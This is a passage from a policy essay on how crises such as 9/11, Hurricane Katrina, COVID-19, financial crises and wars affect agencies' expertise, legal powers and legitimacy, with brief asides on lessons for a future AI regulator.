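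The September 11 attacks seem at first to have improved FEMA's national emergency response teams, which go to disasters to set up a joint command with state officials. The teams had met at least once a year before the attacks, and afterwards they held three or four major exercises. Then the money for exercises ran out. The Senate inquiry found that each team had shrunk from between 125 and 175 members to about 25. The team that went to New Orleans was newly formed, had never trained together and was short of equipment. FEMA's senior field officers had warned Brown in writing in June 2004 that the teams were unprepared, but he didn't reply. He later said that he couldn't get the funding.

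These losses affected the response to the storm. Bill Carwile, who led FEMA's operation in Mississippi, had enough supervisors for the coastal counties but not for the wrecked cities of Gulfport, Biloxi and Pascagoula. FEMA filled the gaps with staff from the US Forest Service and firefighters from cities around the country. Carwile felt lucky that many of his colleagues there had served with him on a national team in earlier years. A count of staff or a list of qualifications would not include what they knew about working together.

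### How far September 11 was to blame

The two inquiries reached different conclusions about the cause. The House report said that the removal of preparedness work, the departure of experienced staff and the state of the response teams made a poor performance in a disaster of that size "all but inevitable". The Senate committee found no evidence that the merger itself was the problem, and blamed the decisions of the department's leaders. It pointed out that the Coast Guard, which rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina, was in the same department. This suggests that an agency could join Homeland Security and still do its old job well. Roberts, though, cites research that found the Coast Guard's new terrorism duties had taken effort away from its other missions.

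The inquiries also heard conflicting evidence about FEMA's budget. Brown claimed that FEMA had lost 14.8 percent of its operating budget since joining the department. The department's finance chief replied that most of that money had moved with the functions it paid for, but conceded that $25 million had come out of FEMA's base budget. Brown had resigned in disgrace and had reason to blame his superiors, but another senior official, Ken Burris, told Senate investigators that FEMA could not afford to fill vacancies because of what it had to pay the department.

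Some of the loss would probably have happened without the September 11 attacks. Half of the workforce was due to become eligible for retirement within five years. President George W. Bush's first FEMA director, Joe Allbaugh, had managed Bush's election campaign and began cutting programmes meant to reduce disaster damage before the attacks. FEMA had 22 political appointees after Witt's reforms and 38 by 2002, and several of the new ones had worked on campaigns but never on a disaster. FEMA therefore lost some expertise simply because the president changed. The loss of preparedness work is most clearly tied to the attacks, because the officials who took that work away from FEMA gave terrorism as the reason.

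### Health workers after COVID-19

The pandemic put the staff of public health agencies under great strain. The best-known figures on departures come from a study by JP Leider and colleagues in the journal *Health Affairs*, which McDill (2023) summarises in *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left their jobs*. The study used the Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey to compare the staff of state and local health agencies in 2017 and 2021. Of the 150,352 employees covered in 2017, 46 percent had left by 2021. The share was 74 percent among people aged 35 or under and 77 percent among those with five years' service or less. The researchers calculated that if departures continued at that pace, as many as 129,000 people, or 57 percent of the workforce, could be gone by 2025.

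Many people read this as a measure of what COVID-19 did to the profession. But the departures began before COVID-19, as the study's own title says. The two surveys were about four years apart, and roughly 30 of those 48 months came before March 2020. If $b$ is the share of staff who left each year before the pandemic and $c$ is the share who left each year during it, the study's result requires only that

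$$(1-b)^{2.5}\,(1-c)^{1.5} = 0.54$$

The total of 46 percent can't show that the pandemic caused an exodus, because the yearly rate of departures could have risen, stayed the same or fallen. If 10 percent of staff were leaving each year before the pandemic, the rate must have doubled to about 21 percent. If about 14 percent were already leaving, the rate didn't change. If 18 percent were leaving, it must have fallen to about 8 percent, which could happen if people put off retiring or changing jobs in an emergency. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know how many people left in each year.

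The evidence from before the pandemic is partial and mixed. The average state health agency lost about 318 employees in the 2016 fiscal year and 296 in 2018, according to *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover*, so departures from state agencies weren't speeding up. But the workforce was already shrinking. *Enumeration of the Public Health Workforce in New York State* cites a fall of almost 10 percent in state health agency staff between 2012 and 2019, and finds that New York's local health departments lost more staff between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic made the need for them greatest.

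The remaining public health staff were stretched during the pandemic. *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts Among Public Health Workers* covers 41,890 of them, using the 2021 PH WINS survey, which ran from September 2021 to January 2022. Of these workers, 72 percent were working on the pandemic response. Half said they needed more staff capacity, the most common answer, and about 27 percent were considering leaving within a year.

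Not all of these people planned to leave government. About 31 percent said they were thinking of leaving at some point, but roughly 12 of those 31 percentage points were people who planned to move to another government job, more than half of them still in public health. Leider's study also counts anyone who left their agency as a departure. An epidemiologist who moves from a county health department to the state is a loss to the county but still works for the public.

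The evidence that the pandemic itself drove people out is stronger for the officials in charge. In Kansas, 51 local health officials from 41 of the state's 105 counties left between March 2020 and August 2021, most of them by resigning, according to *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. About 70 percent of the affected counties were rural or even more sparsely populated, where replacements are presumably hard to find.

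In interviews for *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*, officials explained why people left their posts. One said that everyone from their medical residency who had taken a public-facing post in public health had left it during the pandemic, because all of them had received threats. Another had gone a year and a half without a director of public health nursing. Some also felt that their own county's lawyers would not defend their authority, and several state legislatures passed laws to curb health officials' authority. The interviews don't measure how much turnover rose, but they record why people left, which the national totals don't.

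It matters a great deal to an agency whether it loses veterans or newcomers, and surveys of intentions can be misleading about who will leave. *Understanding the mental health and intention to leave of the public health workforce* found that a third of public health staff in Canada planned to leave within a year, and that people over 50 had almost twice the odds of planning to do so. In Leider's American data, young and new staff actually left at the highest rates. The countries and the questions differ, so both findings may be correct.

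### Why headcount can recover before experience does

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. governmental public health workforce shrank by half in five years* (2023) got Leider's study wrong in its headline. The study counted the people who left and took no account of the people who replaced them. The size of a workforce depends on both:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t - L_t + R_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of staff at the start of year $t$, $L_t$ is the number who leave during the year and $R_t$ is the number of recruits. An agency that loses half its people in four years and replaces them all is the same size as before. The number of state and local government health employees per million residents was about the same in 2023 as in 2000, according to *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends in State and Local Government Health Employees*. The number fell between 2011 and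 2014, and rose in many states between 2020 and 2023 as they hired for the emergency.

Average experience follows a different path. If recruits arrive at the end of the year with no experience, then

$$A_{t+1} = \frac{S_t A_t - L_t a_t + (S_t - L_t)}{S_{t+1}}$$

where $A_t$ is the staff's average experience in years and $a_t$ is the average experience of those who leave. The last term in the numerator is there because everyone who stays gains a year.

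Take an agency of 100 specialists with an average of nine years' experience. In a normal year 10 leave and 10 join, which keeps the average at nine. Then comes a crisis, in which 30 leave and only 10 join, so the agency is down to 80. It recruits hard for the next two years, with 20 joining and 10 leaving in each, and is back to 100 by the end of the third year. How much experience it has by then depends on who left during the crisis:

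| Average experience of those who left in the crisis | Staff average after the crisis year | Staff average when headcount is back to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 9 years | 8.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 15 years | 6.5 years | 5.5 years |

In the middle row, the agency has all its staff back after three years but less than 80 percent of its former experience. A legislature that checked only the staff numbers would think the agency had recovered. With normal turnover from then on, the shortfall in experience shrinks by only a tenth each year, so making up half of it would take about seven more years.

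The top row is probably closest to what happened in public health, since Leider found that newcomers left at much higher rates than everyone else. When newcomers leave, average experience rises at first, and the agency may seem to have kept the people who matter. It loses expertise later, when the veterans retire and few mid-career people are there to replace them.

Years of service are only a rough measure of expertise. In a field that changes quickly, a recruit may know things the veterans don't. An AI testing body such as the one in the US Commerce Department might gain more from someone who spent last year at a frontier developer than from an official with ten years in government. But the recruit would still have to learn to write an order that a court will uphold.

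### Money that runs out

US public health departments have been through several cycles of emergency funding. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, Congress gave the states about $940 million in 2002 through a grant for public health emergencies. By 2020 the grant had fallen to about $675 million, before adjusting for inflation. Local health departments also lost more than 23,000 positions in 2008 and 2009 because of the recession that began in December 2007. Health departments entered the pandemic with fewer staff than they once had, and then received a large amount of money at once.

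Congress provided more than $800 billion to support the states' COVID-19 responses, and staffing at local health departments grew by about 19 percent between 2019 and 2022. Orozco Rodriguez (2024) reports in *Boom, now bust* that public health leaders warned even then that the money would run out. By September 2024 it was running out, and states were cutting the budgets that support local departments.

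A 19 percent increase in staff is compatible with Leider's finding that nearly half of the workforce left, but together they imply a very inexperienced workforce. If a department had 100 people in 2019, lost about 14 percent of its existing staff each year, and had 119 people in 2022, only 63 of the original 100 would remain. Almost half of the staff would then have less than three years' service. This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different surveys and Leider's also covers state agencies. But it suggests that many of the people who lost their jobs when the grants ended had only recently learned how to do them.

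In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $11.4 billion in unexpired pandemic-era grants to health departments and other organisations, saying the pandemic was over. Health departments had been using much of this money for other work, such as tracking infectious diseases. Minnesota's health department laid off 170 people within days. Dallas County laid off staff and cancelled dozens of vaccination clinics while Texas was dealing with a measles outbreak.

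Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and a federal judge blocked the cancellations in those places, first in April and then with a longer-lasting order in May. In February 2026 the administration moved to cancel about $600 million more in health grants to four states with Democratic governors, and another judge temporarily blocked that move. These orders kept the money available while the cases continued, but health departments can't easily recruit for jobs whose funding depends on the next ruling. In 2021 Congress funded a separate grant of about $3 billion so that health departments could hire and keep staff, and that grant is due to end in November 2027.

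The expiry of pandemic grants was a predictable result of paying for staff with emergency money. Their cancellation, by contrast, was the decision of a new administration that also cut health agencies' permanent staff. Still, temporary grants were easier to cancel than ordinary budgets because officials could say that the emergency had ended.

FEMA's reservists work only during disasters. The agency hired many new ones when four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, let them go at the end of the season, and then froze hiring to save money. When Katrina arrived a year later, FEMA had about 4,000 reservists, of whom only 40 to 50 percent were usually available. It lifted the freeze within days and went on to add more than 4,000 people, most of whom would have been more useful if they had already worked through a hurricane.

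Short-term posts are an inefficient way to acquire expertise. If a job takes one year to learn, someone on a two-year grant spends half of it learning, while someone who stays for ten years spends a tenth. Experienced colleagues also have to teach new hires, usually when they are busiest.

Temporary posts can also last too long. In 2004, federal personnel officials found that some of FEMA's "temporary" employees seemed to have worked there continuously for ten years or more. They did the same jobs as permanent colleagues but often with worse benefits, which hurt morale and gave them a reason to leave.

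### When a crisis brings experts in

A crisis can also draw skilled people into government. FEMA's recovery began with its failed response to Hurricane Andrew. Roberts argues that its reputation had to reach its lowest point before the president, Congress and the agency's factions would agree to change it. Witt brought in career emergency managers and stayed for eight years. He also had some luck, since no catastrophic disaster struck in that time and federal disaster spending was rising. Most of the improvement in leadership was gone within a few years of his departure because the next president could appoint whomever he liked.

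A technical failure brought software engineers into the US government in 2013. HealthCare.gov, the website for buying insurance under President Obama's health law, barely worked when it opened that October. A small group of engineers, some of them from technology companies, came to help officials and contractors repair it, and by December most users could get through. In August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service to do similar work across the government, and put one of those engineers, Mikey Dickerson of Google, in charge.

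Members of the Digital Service usually came for a year or two and could stay for at most four, which made it easier to recruit people who didn't want a career in government. In January 2025, when the service was more than ten years old, President Trump turned it into the home of his cost-cutting initiative, the Department of Government Efficiency. The following month the administration dismissed about 40 of the existing staff, and 21 others resigned in protest.

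Britain's Vaccine Taskforce used outside experts for an even shorter time. In May 2020 the government appointed Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent decades investing in new drugs, to lead it. Her team signed early contracts for several vaccines, including the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which Britain began using that December. Bingham left at the end of the year, as planned. In 2022 the government closed the taskforce and divided its remaining work between two other bodies.

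Public enthusiasm can also bring in people at the start of their careers. Applications to American master's courses in public health rose by about 20 percent in 2020. According to a news report that Roberts cites, the FBI expected to hire 900 new agents in 2002, after September 11. But it was also moving 518 agents from drug crime to counterterrorism, so some of the gain in counterterrorism was a loss to drug enforcement. New agents and graduates also need years to become experts.

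People who join an agency for a year or two can repair a website or buy a vaccine, because those jobs can be finished. They are less suited to inspecting the same companies year after year, because much of an inspector's value comes from remembering what a company promised last time. A regulator that relied on two-year appointments would replace about half its staff every year, and the typical inspector at any given time would have been there for about a year.

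## How crises weaken an agency's legitimacy and legal powers

An agency can keep its experienced staff and still lose the powers they need. During the first eighteen months of the pandemic, legislators in at least 16 American states limited health officials' power to require masks, quarantine or isolation, so even officials who stayed in their jobs had less authority. Such losses tend to begin when an agency has to act before anyone knows how serious the danger is, and some of its decisions turn out to be costly or wrong. Politicians then take sides over its conduct, and a legislature or court removes some of its powers.

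### Why a sound decision can look like a mistake

Suppose officials face a new disease that has a 30 percent chance of being severe. Closing schools would do 10 units of harm. Leaving them open would do 100 units if the disease turned out to be severe, and none if it was mild. The expected harm of leaving them open is 30 units, so the officials should close them. But there is a 70 percent chance that the disease will be mild, and then parents will see only the harm done by closing schools.

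Even if a disease is severe and a closure works, nobody can identify the people the closure saved. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide was easier to defend because Americans could see the birth defects the drug had caused in Europe. An AI regulator that suspended models whenever it saw a 30 percent chance of danger would rarely have such a comparison, and developers could truthfully complain that most suspensions had been unnecessary.

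Agencies also make mistakes. In early 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, told healthy people not to wear masks, then reversed that advice in April. In May 2021 it said vaccinated people could stop wearing masks indoors, but in July, as a new variant spread, it told many of them to start again. In Puerto Rico, Governor Wanda Vázquez issued 48 executive orders on the pandemic between March and December 2020. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* describes her successor's first orders as contradictory and argues they misled people and increased infections.

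The restrictions were so broad that almost everyone had a stake in whether officials were right. About 3.9 billion people were under stay-at-home orders by April 2020, according to *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and support for such measures varied partly with people's politics. In the United States, the dispute turned partisan within weeks. On 17 April 2020, President Trump posted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!", one day after his administration had published guidelines for lifting restrictions in stages. From then on, voters could judge a health order by which party supported it rather than by the evidence for it.

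### What the states took away

KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat* reviewed hundreds of bills and found that legislators in all 50 states had proposed curbing public health powers. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened those powers. In three more, an executive order, a ballot initiative or a state supreme court ruling had limited them.

The Center for Public Health Law Research (2021) at Temple University used a narrower definition, counting only laws that limited the emergency authority of governors or state health officials. It found such laws in 11 states in June 2021 and in 19 that November. By 20 May 2022, 21 states had them (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022).

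Platt, Moran-McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022*, found that only 191 of 1,531 bills on emergency health authority from January 2021 to May 2022 became law, or about one in eight. Some of those 191 laws expanded officials' powers rather than limiting them.

Some of the new laws limited how long an emergency could last. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's disaster declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Other laws let elected politicians overrule health officials. In March 2021, Ohio's legislature overrode Governor Mike DeWine's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders. DeWine and most of the legislators who overrode him were Republicans, so the dispute was not only between the parties. Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit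 Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021) confirms that Ohio was not the only state to act over its governor's objections.

The most restrictive laws banned particular measures. At least nine states banned or limited mask mandates, and at least 17 banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports, or made vaccine requirements easier to avoid, according to the KFF Health News review as published by Medical Xpress (2021). Arkansas banned most mask mandates in April 2021. That August, with infections rising, Governor Asa Hutchinson said he wished he had not signed the law, and a judge temporarily blocked it a few days later.

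A time limit leaves officials free to act in the first weeks of an outbreak, when speed matters most, while a ban removes a measure for as long as the law stands, sometimes for other diseases too. Katie Moran-McCabe of the Temple centre told The Nation's Health that the new laws could stop officials from acting against diseases other than COVID-19. The Network for Public Health Law's *Analysis of State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections* (2022) says that legislators passed the laws in haste and that many of the laws will also weaken everyday public health work. The Network supports health officials and has reason to stress what they lost, but Hutchinson's change of mind fits its claim that legislators acted hastily.

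The May 2022 count of 21 states doesn't reliably show how many limits are in force now, because legislatures have met several times since then and courts have ruled on some of the laws. Many limits have probably survived, because KFF Health News described the laws it counted as permanent, and Pennsylvania could undo its amendment only by amending the constitution again.

### What the courts took away

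Early in the pandemic, most judges upheld emergency health orders. Many relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 case in which the US Supreme Court let a city fine people who refused smallpox vaccination.

In May 2020 Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order by four votes to three, mainly because the health secretary had issued it without going through the state's rule-making procedure. In October 2020 Michigan's supreme court ruled, also by four to three, that a 1945 law gave the governor too much power. The Michigan ruling had limited practical effect at first, because the state health department reissued many of the same rules within days under a separate public health law.

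The US Supreme Court became less willing to let pandemic limits on worship stand after its membership changed. In May 2020 it voted five to four against blocking California's limits on attendance at worship. That November, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked similar limits in New York by the same margin. New York's limits were stricter, but Barrett's vote was decisive. Officials might have kept more of their powers if the pandemic had begun a few years earlier.

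Two later rulings matter more for other regulators. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evicting tenants. The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the majority thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the agency power over rental housing. In January 2022 the court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. But on the same day it allowed a vaccine mandate for staff at health facilities that receive federal money.

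In June 2022 the Supreme Court cited both rulings when it limited the Environmental Protection Agency's power over emissions from power plants. It held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, a rule called the major questions doctrine. Rulings against emergency powers set precedents, as Higgs said rulings in their favour do, and they can bind agencies uninvolved in the crisis. An AI regulator that tried to withdraw a widely used model under an old product-safety law would have to satisfy the same doctrine.

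### Trust in doctors and in the CDC

*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) is the largest American survey on medical trust in this period, covering 443,455 adults in 24 rounds between April 2020 and January 2024. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 percent to 40.1 percent, and trust fell in every demographic group.

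The respondents came from online panels that reward people for taking surveys, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the census. The change in the question's wording is a bigger problem. Until August 2022 the researchers asked about trust to handle the coronavirus outbreak, and afterwards about trust to do what is right in general. Perlis and colleagues gave both versions to 4,001 people and found a correlation of 0.76. People who gave trusting answers to one version therefore tended to do so on the other, but one version could still draw lower answers from everybody. Trust was already falling before the change, so the wording can't explain all of the decline.

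Starting in April 2020 also makes the fall look larger, because that was close to the peak of the early rally in public support. Perlis and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which 65 percent of Americans rated physicians' ethical standards high or very high in 2019, 77 percent in 2020 and 56 percent in 2023. The 2023 figure was 21 points below 2020 but nine points below 2019, which is still a substantial loss.

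In 2023, people with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals had about five times the odds of having had a COVID-19 vaccine as people with no trust in them, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics. The difference was almost the same for flu vaccines, so distrust extends beyond the disputed measure. This is a correlation, but people's trust in one survey round also predicted whether they would get vaccinated by the next.

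Partisanship explains only part of the distrust. In a simple count of the 2023 respondents, 51 percent of Democrats had a lot of trust, compared with 39 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of independents and others. In the explanations of 200 people with little or no trust, the most common complaint was that doctors put money before patients, followed by poor care. Americans made both complaints long before 2020.

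Trust in the agencies that issue public health orders is more relevant to state capacity than trust in doctors. Gallup found that 64 percent of Americans rated the CDC's work excellent or good in 2019, and 40 percent in 2021. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share with at least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in autumn 2025. Much of the later decline was among Democrats, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed the CDC's vaccine advisers and forced out its director. The pandemic probably accounts for most of the drop by 2021, but not for the later decline.

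SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues asked 4,208 American adults in 2022 why they did or didn't trust public health agencies. Trust depended less on whether people thought the agencies had controlled COVID-19 than on whether they saw the advice as clear and scientific. People with little trust mostly thought the advice was inconsistent and politically influenced. This is fairly encouraging for regulators, who can't prevent every disaster but have some control over how they explain their decisions.

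### Politics after financial crises

A crisis can also weaken the governments and legislatures on which agencies depend. The longest record of this comes from banking crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 parliamentary elections and 103 financial crises in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. Far-right parties won an average of about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after. Far-left parties made no significant gain.

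Hard times might produce this result without any banking failure, so the researchers compared recessions that came with a financial crisis with recessions that didn't. In simplified form, they estimated

$$y_{i,t+h} - y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \theta_N N_{it} + \theta_F F_{it} + \text{controls}$$

where $y$ is the far-right vote in country $i$, $t$ is the year the recession began and $h$ is the number of years since then. $N$ is 1 for an ordinary recession and $F$ is 1 for a financial one. The controls are economic growth and inflation. Far-right votes rose by about 30 percent relative to their earlier level within five years of a financial recession, while ordinary recessions had little or no effect. The effects of financial crises were also much stronger than those of deep slumps without a banking crisis.

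The 30 percent estimate is smaller than the rise from 6 to 10 percent, an increase of about two-thirds, because it comes from a different set of episodes and controls for economic conditions. Both results show an increase, and the finding holds when the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis are excluded. In Norway, a typical case from outside those periods, the Progress Party's share of the vote rose from 3.7 percent in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, two years after a banking crisis.

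Parliaments also fragmented. Funke and colleagues measured this as the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different parties:

$$F = 1 - \sum_i \frac{n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of seats party $i$ holds and $N$ is the total. In a 100-seat parliament split evenly between two parties, $F$ is about 0.51. If five parties hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 seats, it is about 0.74, and no two parties can form a majority unless the largest is one of them.

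Most of this damage is temporary. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) report in *The political aftermath of financial crises* that ten years after a financial crisis, the far-right vote, the government's share of the vote and fragmentation no longer differed significantly from their historical averages. Only the number of parties stayed higher. Ten years is still a long time for a new regulator, which needs political support for its first budgets and appointments.

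Funke and colleagues suggest two reasons why a banking crisis does more political damage than an equally deep slump. Voters may see it as the inexcusable result of policy failures and favouritism, whereas an oil shock or a war seems to come from outside. Governments also tend to rescue the banks, which voters resent. Funke and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. If blame is the reason, an AI disaster caused by a company the government had favoured could have similar political effects, even at a much lower economic cost.

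There is less evidence that a weakened government then fails to pass reforms. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, found that after a banking crisis the governing coalition's vote share was more than 6 percentage points lower and the opposition's was 8 points higher, whichever parties were in power. They also used an International Monetary Fund database that scores seven kinds of financial policy, from bank supervision to interest rate controls. Scores often changed after crises, but usually by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, adopting Basel I, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, would move the supervision score by about 0.33.

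A small average doesn't prove gridlock, because the scale measures liberalisation, so one country's tighter rules can cancel out another's looser ones. When Mian and colleagues looked for large changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. They found that large reforms were less likely where the governing coalition was weak, but they call the evidence on stalled reform "less clear-cut" than the evidence on polarisation.

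The Dodd-Frank Act fits their account in one respect. Democrats controlled both chambers when Congress passed it, and they lost the House four months later. A similar bill would probably have failed the next year. But a divided legislature also struggles to repeal laws, so gridlock can protect an agency's existing powers as well as deny it new ones.

### Emergency powers and democratic decline

Governments can also damage the state by taking too much power in a crisis. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59 percent, which suggests the estimate is sensitive to the method.

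*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) explains that elected leaders who want more power prefer to take it gradually and with a legal justification, because open coups provoke uprisings and foreign pressure. An emergency gives them both the power and a reason for needing it. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people from their jobs, many of them judges, teachers and officials, and to close about 1,500 civil groups. In Mann's terms, Erdoğan gained despotic power while the state lost people who had carried out its decisions.

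One objection is that fragile democracies declare emergencies more often, which could by itself produce the whole result. Suppose emergencies have no effect on the risk of serious decline, which is 1 percent a year in each of 80 sound democracies and 5 percent in each of 20 fragile ones. If four countries of each kind are under an emergency, the average risk is 3 percent among those eight and about 1.7 percent among the other 92. A researcher who couldn't tell the sound democracies from the fragile ones would find a risk 77 percent higher under emergencies.

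Lührmann and Rooney reduced this problem by adjusting for economic development, inequality and other factors. But they couldn't adjust for everything that makes a democracy fragile, and in their 2019 abstract they called emergencies a possible "symptom of a seriously ill democracy". Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and such a crisis could itself harm democracy.

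Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, found a link between emergencies declared over man-made domestic events and democratic decline in established democracies between 1973 and 2018, but found no such link for natural disasters. This suggests that declaring an emergency isn't enough on its own to damage democracy. The political conflict probably causes much of the harm, or gives leaders a better excuse for abuse. An AI disaster would count as man-made, so an emergency declared after one might carry more of this risk than one declared after a flood.

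Some governments break their own rules when they declare emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13 percent, and found that unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among domestic emergencies, they were also more common in countries whose constitutions allow an emergency on many grounds.

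### Telling repair from damage

Supporters of the state laws that limited health officials say the laws corrected an abuse. In North Carolina, Governor Roy Cooper had lifted the statewide restrictions on the general public by the end of July 2021 but kept his emergency powers. *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* reports that Republican legislators argued that these powers were meant for short events such as hurricanes, and that using them for so long undermined democratic government. The state of emergency ended in August 2022, after more than two years. Under a law that took effect in 2023, a statewide emergency can last beyond 30 days only if other elected officials agree, and beyond 60 only if the legislature extends it.

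Some evidence supports them. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) compared countries' constitutions and found that the more advantages the emergency rules gave the executive, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. They hadn't expected this, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result counts against the assumption that an executive with more emergency power will handle a disaster better. It doesn't show that limits save lives, because badly governed countries might also write more permissive constitutions. Peltz adds that abuse is less likely where there is an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate, and carefully designed emergency rules.

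This evidence suggests that requiring governors to seek renewal of their orders is more likely to repair legitimacy than banning mask or vaccine requirements. Renewal makes the legislature share responsibility for an unpopular order, which may help people accept it. A ban prevents officials from using a measure even when the public and the legislature would support it, at least until the legislature can meet and repeal the ban.

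A limit on an agency's powers can help or hurt, depending on how much it delays action and how much it raises compliance. Suppose patients with some disease are infectious for ten days, and a health officer can order them to isolate on day two. If half comply, the order removes an average of four infectious days per patient. If the officer must first get a county board's approval, which takes two more days, compliance has to rise above about 67 percent for the order to remove more infectious days than before. At 75 percent it removes 4.5 days per patient, and at 60 percent it removes 3.6.

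To find out which is happening, researchers would need records of how quickly officials acted and how many people complied, both in states that changed their laws and in states that didn't. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading, because the states that limited health powers mostly had Republican legislatures and already differed in vaccination rates and trust before they changed their laws. The outbreaks compared would also have to involve similar diseases, since people are more likely to obey a quarantine for Ebola than for flu.

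Surveys could test more directly whether the limits restore legitimacy. If they do, trust in health agencies should recover faster in states that adopted them than in states that didn't, especially among people who opposed the pandemic orders. If trust stays low and officials respond more slowly to the next outbreak, the limits will have reduced the state's capacity without making its remaining powers more acceptable.

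## What decides whether a crisis builds or damages capacity

After the September 11 attacks, US security agencies gained surveillance powers while FEMA lost much of its ability to prepare for floods. The size of a shock alone therefore can't explain what happens to an agency. Scholars have looked for better explanations mainly in the history of war, because wars leave long records of taxes and debts.

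### How war built states in Europe

Tilly (1985) claimed in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* that "war makes states", although the rulers who fought did not set out to create modern states. A ruler who wanted to fight needed men, food and money, and had to take them from the population. That required tax collectors, accountants, police and courts, which remained after the war and helped the ruler control local rivals. Where people resisted, rulers often had to grant them rights or a representative assembly.

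Tilly thought that more expensive activities generally left more organisation behind. Prussia had a small population and wanted an army as large as its neighbours', so it built a very large bureaucracy. England had a rich commercial economy, so it could raise a lot of money with a fairly small tax administration. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

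Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and he warned against using Europe's past to predict the future of poorer countries. He also observed that European states that put little effort into war were likely to disappear, so the survivors are a biased sample. In the twentieth century, a government could get weapons from a superpower and survive without building much of a tax system.

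### Capacity as an investment

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson formally model the link between war and state capacity. Their model covers two periods in a country with two groups, one of which governs. The government's fiscal capacity limits how much tax it can collect, and its legal capacity limits how well it can enforce contracts. The government can invest in raising both limits in the first period, but the benefit comes only in the second, when the other group may be in power.

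A simplified version shows why a government might not bother. Suppose the governing group cares only about its own members. The value to them of being able to collect one more dollar of tax in the second period is

$$B = q(v - e) + (1 - q)(s - e)$$

Here $q$ is the chance of a foreign threat to both groups, $v$ is what a dollar of defence is worth to the governing group under that threat, $e$ is that group's share of the tax bill, and $s$ is its chance of still being in power. If there is no threat, whoever governs keeps the dollar.

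Suppose $e$ is 0.5, $v$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 0.3. With a 10 percent chance of a threat, $B$ is −0.08, so the group would refuse a better tax office even if it were free, because its rivals would probably end up using it. With a 30 percent chance of a threat, $B$ is 0.16 and the investment may be worthwhile. Political stability can also make $B$ positive. If the chance of a threat stays at 10 percent but the group has a 60 percent chance of keeping power, $B$ is 0.19.

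In the full model, a government invests more in state capacity if it expects to need common defence in the future, but less if it needs the money now, so a war already under way can delay this investment. A regulator has a similar problem during an emergency, because the staff who would train recruits are busy responding to it.

Besley and Persson compared their predictions with the share of years that each country spent in foreign wars between 1816, or its independence, and 1975. Countries that were at war for a larger share of those years now rely less on trade taxes and more on income taxes, and they score higher on most measures of legal capacity. But Besley and Persson make no claim about cause, and they note that the data omit states that disappeared. Some correlations weaken when they compare countries only within the same region, so the results may partly reflect other differences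 between western Europe and places such as Africa.

The effect also depends on the kind of war. Besley and Persson (2008), in *Wars and state capacity*, argue that civil war lowers investment in taxation because the groups are fighting each other. *External threats, political turnover and fiscal capacity* adds that a foreign threat doesn't always unite a country, and can lead to civil war where factions are already competing for power.

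The 2009 model is seriously limited as a guide to regulators because it assumes that capacity never wears out. In the model, a crisis can delay new investment but can't destroy capacity a state already has. Legal powers may be that durable, but expertise isn't, because people leave and forget.

### Why Latin America's wars had different results

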